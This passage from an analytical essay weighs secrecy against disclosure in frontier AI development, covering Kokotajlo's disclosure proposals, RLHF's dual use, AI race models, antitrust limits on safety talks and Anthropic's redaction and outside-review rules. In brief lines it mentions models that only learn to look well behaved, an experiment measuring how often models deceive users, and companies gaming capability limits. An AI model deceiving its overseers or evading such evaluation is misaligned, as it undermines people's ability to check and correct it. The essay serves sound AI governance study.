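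He had also believed that openness would cause a race, but changed his mind because the race was happening anyway. He expected rivals to go about as fast as they could whatever the leader announced, and he expected the Chinese government to find out through spying. He cited as a precedent the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

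Kokotajlo wanted chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, with commitments or regulations to make the promise hard to break. Once a company's systems reached agreed scores on certain tests, it would publish the best results of its internal models. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally, to look for faults and do alignment research. It would also publish and keep updating a "safety case", its argument for why it isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise this in public without asking permission. The company would keep the weights private. Kokotajlo estimated that these measures would apply 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety of the systems. The reports on internal models that Anthropic publishes under its own 2026 policy partly overlap with this proposal, but Anthropic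 can change that policy.

One reader objected that these disclosures would greatly speed up rivals. Competitors can learn from published scores which directions work, and can use the scores to persuade investors. A competitor could also train its own model on another model's answers, which is known as distillation. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide because the rivals with most to gain may be other American companies, which probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the project. Careful companies may also guard their secrets best, in which case they would lose the most from disclosure.

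Supporters of disclosure can reply that an industry-wide rule is different from a sacrifice by one company. Narrowing the leading company's advantage does little harm unless it would have used that advantage to improve safety. People in the industry and their investors often have a fair idea of what the leaders are doing, whereas legislators without a credible source can dismiss the same rumours as hype. Misuse is also easier to prevent when the company monitors ten thousand known researchers instead of millions of customers.

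Bostrom had examined both effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so free publication spreads the benefits of AI quickly and cheaply, and makes it harder for a small group to monopolise them. He judged the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. Openness becomes more dangerous as advanced AI approaches. If everyone can build on the same published research, the front-runner's lead shrinks, and a company that is barely ahead would lose first place if it adopted a safety method that caused delay or limited performance. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety measures and developers' goals, and was warier of openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities.

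By that standard, Kokotajlo's proposals carry different risks. A rival would learn little from a safety case about how to build a stronger system, provided the company could leave out technical details of its training. The rival could use internal scores as a target. Giving ten thousand researchers access is most likely to make the race closer, because it would give the rival a chance to copy some of the model's abilities. A government concerned about both dangers could require the safety case and the scores first, and begin by giving access to a much smaller group of researchers.

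The table sets the three positions beside Karnofsky's proposal of 2022.

| Position | Safety methods | Capability information | Training methods | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy by default (MIRI, Conjecture) | Internal if they might also advance capabilities | Internal if it might speed up AGI | Secret | Secret by implication |
| Publish capability information (Christiano) | Outside his argument | Public, including tests and results | Only minor design details that are hard to separate from results | Outside his argument |
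| Required disclosure (Kokotajlo) | Public safety case; outsiders do alignment research on internal models | Public, including internal models | No general duty to publish | Secret, with monitored access to the models |
| Selective sharing (Karnofsky, 2022) | Public where possible | Selected people for the most striking evidence | Mostly secret; dual-use methods case by case | Secret |

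## Where the views part and what the evidence shows

None of the four positions calls for publishing the weights of a dangerous model. They differ on whether anyone can publish safety research without helping people build stronger systems, whether news about capabilities makes rivals race, and whether companies can keep information within a chosen group.

### Can safety findings be separated from capability findings?

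Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main test case because it came out of safety work and companies used it to make chatbots people would pay for. Christiano worked on the method from 2017 to 2020 and defended that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He was judging his own work, but others can check his reasons.

Christiano started from what he considered the simplest plausible plan for alignment, in which people, perhaps with help from AI, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. He thought researchers needed a working basic version before they could make much progress on the plan's weaknesses, such as models that only learn to look well behaved.

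He also doubted that the method mattered much commercially at the time. Companies could do nearly as well with imitation learning, in which a model copies examples written by people, and could patch many of the remaining faults in cruder ways. Human feedback would matter more later, but by then somebody else would probably have developed it. He thought work on human feedback was good for safety only if it addressed a real alignment problem.

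A critic replied in the comments that this was a strange belief to hold just after the success of ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed little from GPT-3 apart from human feedback. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

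That estimate probably gives human feedback too much credit, because ChatGPT was also built on a newer model than GPT-3 and OpenAI let people use it free through a simple chat page. But the training made a large difference to users. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The smaller model had also learned from examples written by people, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from imitation alone, which is what Christiano and his critic disagreed about.

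Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the team that built ChatGPT would have developed training with human feedback, or something equally good, without the earlier safety work. If companies had never adopted the method, it would most likely have been because cruder alternatives worked just as well. Either way, the safety researchers would have sped up AI only a little. But by the same argument, if someone else would have developed the method a year later, the early work gave alignment research at most a year's head start.

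The case counts against sorting research by topic, since the same training made models better at following instructions and easier to sell.

Methods of checking on a developer are easier to separate from knowledge of how to train models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing, employee-like access who verify its safety practices and report incidents. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four such organisations. A company can adopt this practice without learning how Anthropic trains its models. However, this is an easy case because embedding inspectors is a way of organising oversight and involves no technical discovery. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for adopting it.

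Researchers could answer part of the question by experiment. They would take several copies of one model, give each the same training budget, and use a new safety method on only half of them. They would then measure how often each copy deceives its users and, separately, how much useful work it can do. Repeating this for twenty methods before publication would give a reasonable estimate of how often safety and capability improve together. The experiment wouldn't measure how much investment a popular product like ChatGPT attracts, because researchers can't observe what would have happened without its release in 2022.

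### Does capability information speed up races or prompt caution?

The effect of information about capabilities depends partly on how much a small lead is worth. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state can give up some safety for better performance in the race, and a disaster would harm all of them.

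They call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning by more. At zero decisiveness, every competitor is equally likely to win however hard it tries. A simple formula, not necessarily theirs, illustrates this. Suppose a company's odds of winning equal the ratio of its performance to its rival's, raised to some power. If two companies are level and one gains a 10% advantage in performance by skipping safety tests, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when the power is 1, to 72% when it is 10, and to 99% when it is 50. A company might accept a greater risk of disaster for near-certain victory, but it probably wouldn't for a gain of two percentage points.

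In the model, capabilities can be unknown to everyone, known privately, so that each competitor knows only its own, or known publicly. When capabilities become public, competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, but those who discover that they are close may cut corners on safety to get ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues report in their summary that the race is perfectly safe under all three conditions when decisiveness is low, because luck matters too much for risk-taking to be worthwhile. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first the most dangerous condition, because a competitor who can't see its rivals may wrongly believe it is behind and take risks to catch up. Public information becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, assumed the extreme case,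 in which the more capable competitor always wins.

In Karnofsky's scenario, winning the race could well be highly decisive, since the first company with safe and powerful AI might be able to contain everyone else. Amodei's account of 2026 supports this. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. If a company's lead compounds in this way, even a small lead matters a great deal. But Magma may be as much as two years ahead, and a rival that learned this might see no point in cutting corners.

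The model can show that secrecy about capabilities doesn't always make a race safer, but not how decisive the AI race is. It also leaves out some of Karnofsky's concerns, because news about capabilities in the model neither brings in new competitors nor helps existing ones work out what to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

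Expert opinion is another kind of evidence. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed people on whether its funding of capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do, would accelerate AI. Informed people can say what they expect, but they can't observe what would have happened without the benchmarks, and those who know one another may share the same mistakes. Their reasons matter more than how many of them gave each answer. One sceptic of the hope that evaluations will prompt caution thought nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities. He preferred immediate hard limits on capabilities, though he thought tests could help enforce them.

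A recent exchange between two leading companies provides some evidence of caution. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. He proposed that developers agree on limits they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's record and calling for shared ways of measuring progress.

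Outside researchers also took OpenAI's figures as a reason to slow down. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought the graph showed remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. They supported a limit on pre-training perplexity but warned that companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text poorly but could still be extremely capable.

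These are all public reactions from people who already wanted to slow down. A competitor that responded to the same graph by ordering more chips would have had no reason to announce it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development as needed if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment lapses if the company stops believing it has a significant lead. Anthropic could therefore slow down on learning that its rivals are far behind, or continue on learning that one is close, much as in the race model. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

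Better evidence would come from companies' internal plans. If capability information speeds up a race, those plans should show companies starting training runs earlier or testing for less time after they learn of a rival's progress. If it prompts caution, the plans should show later starts or longer testing. Embedded evaluators may be able to compare plans from before and after a rival's announcement, and doing so for a dozen announcements would be far more informative than another survey.

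### Can sharing stay selective?

Karnofsky wanted careful companies to tell trusted competitors things they would not tell the public. US antitrust law makes some of these conversations risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits, and judge others under the "rule of reason" by their effects on competition. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when the benefits are clear.

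As Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September 2026 four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

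The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. It treats the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept this reasoning, a company that follows Karnofsky's advice and seeks legal permission early could create evidence against itself.

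Most of the antitrust experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed giving AI companies an exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators, such as a letter in which the Department of Justice reviews a proposed arrangement. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets courts excuse a loss of competition because of a safety benefit. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the experts or publish a count. It also asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the answers apply less directly to sharing safety fixes, which leaves companies free to compete.

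Washington has also been unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (Law360) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could make the world safer and also protect the companies already ahead.

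Companies share some information selectively without an exemption. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This comes close to the sharing Karnofsky had in mind for trusted parties. A company can warn its competitors about a trick that defeats a model's safeguards without explaining how it built the model. However, the agreement covers every Forum member, and membership is weak evidence that a company is cautious.

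Anthropic has more detailed rules for sharing its risk assessments. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The company may redact material to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, or for reasons the policy doesn't list. It must disclose that each redaction exists and should try to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full report, which makes a misleading redaction harder to hide.

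Outside reviewers see nearly everything. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. The reviewers then publish their opinion of the report and its redactions. They may also publish anything else they like, including complaints about Anthropic, except confidential information such as a model's design, cost or size.

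This is a real attempt at the kind of review Karnofsky wanted, but it has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic must seek outside review only if it concludes that a model can automate AI research and its own leaders or trustees judge the public report significantly redacted, though the trustees can also request a review at any time. Second, the intellectual-property exception protects trade secrets even when releasing them would not be dangerous, so it can protect sales as well as keep incautious companies from catching up, which was Karnofsky's reason for secrecy.

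METR, formerly ARC Evals, has more freedom. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI lets its embedded assessors publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Under either arrangement, the public learns what the evaluators conclude without seeing all the evidence, so much depends on how narrowly the companies interpret their right to redact.

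Anthropic has also begun to publish information that Karnofsky's 2022 scheme would probably have kept to selected people. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model on a general measure of capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

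Kaplan's curves show how fast Anthropic is improving but not how, so a rival can't use them to copy the models, though the curves could still help it. 机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than people often assume. A rival that had attributed Anthropic's progress to computing power alone now knows to look for better methods, an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

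Karnofsky asked for legal frameworks and for processes to decide what to publish. Anthropic now has such a process for its risk reports, and contracts govern what its evaluators may reveal. Competitors have an agreement for exchanging warnings, but no secure legal basis for discussing how fast to develop AI. A ruling in the subscribers' suit, or a letter from the Department of Justice about a specific proposal, could clarify when safety talks become an illegal agreement. The best evidence of how well these arrangements work would be a count, over several years, of how often confidential information leaked from evaluators and partner companies, and how often reviewers found that a redaction had hidden something the public needed to know.
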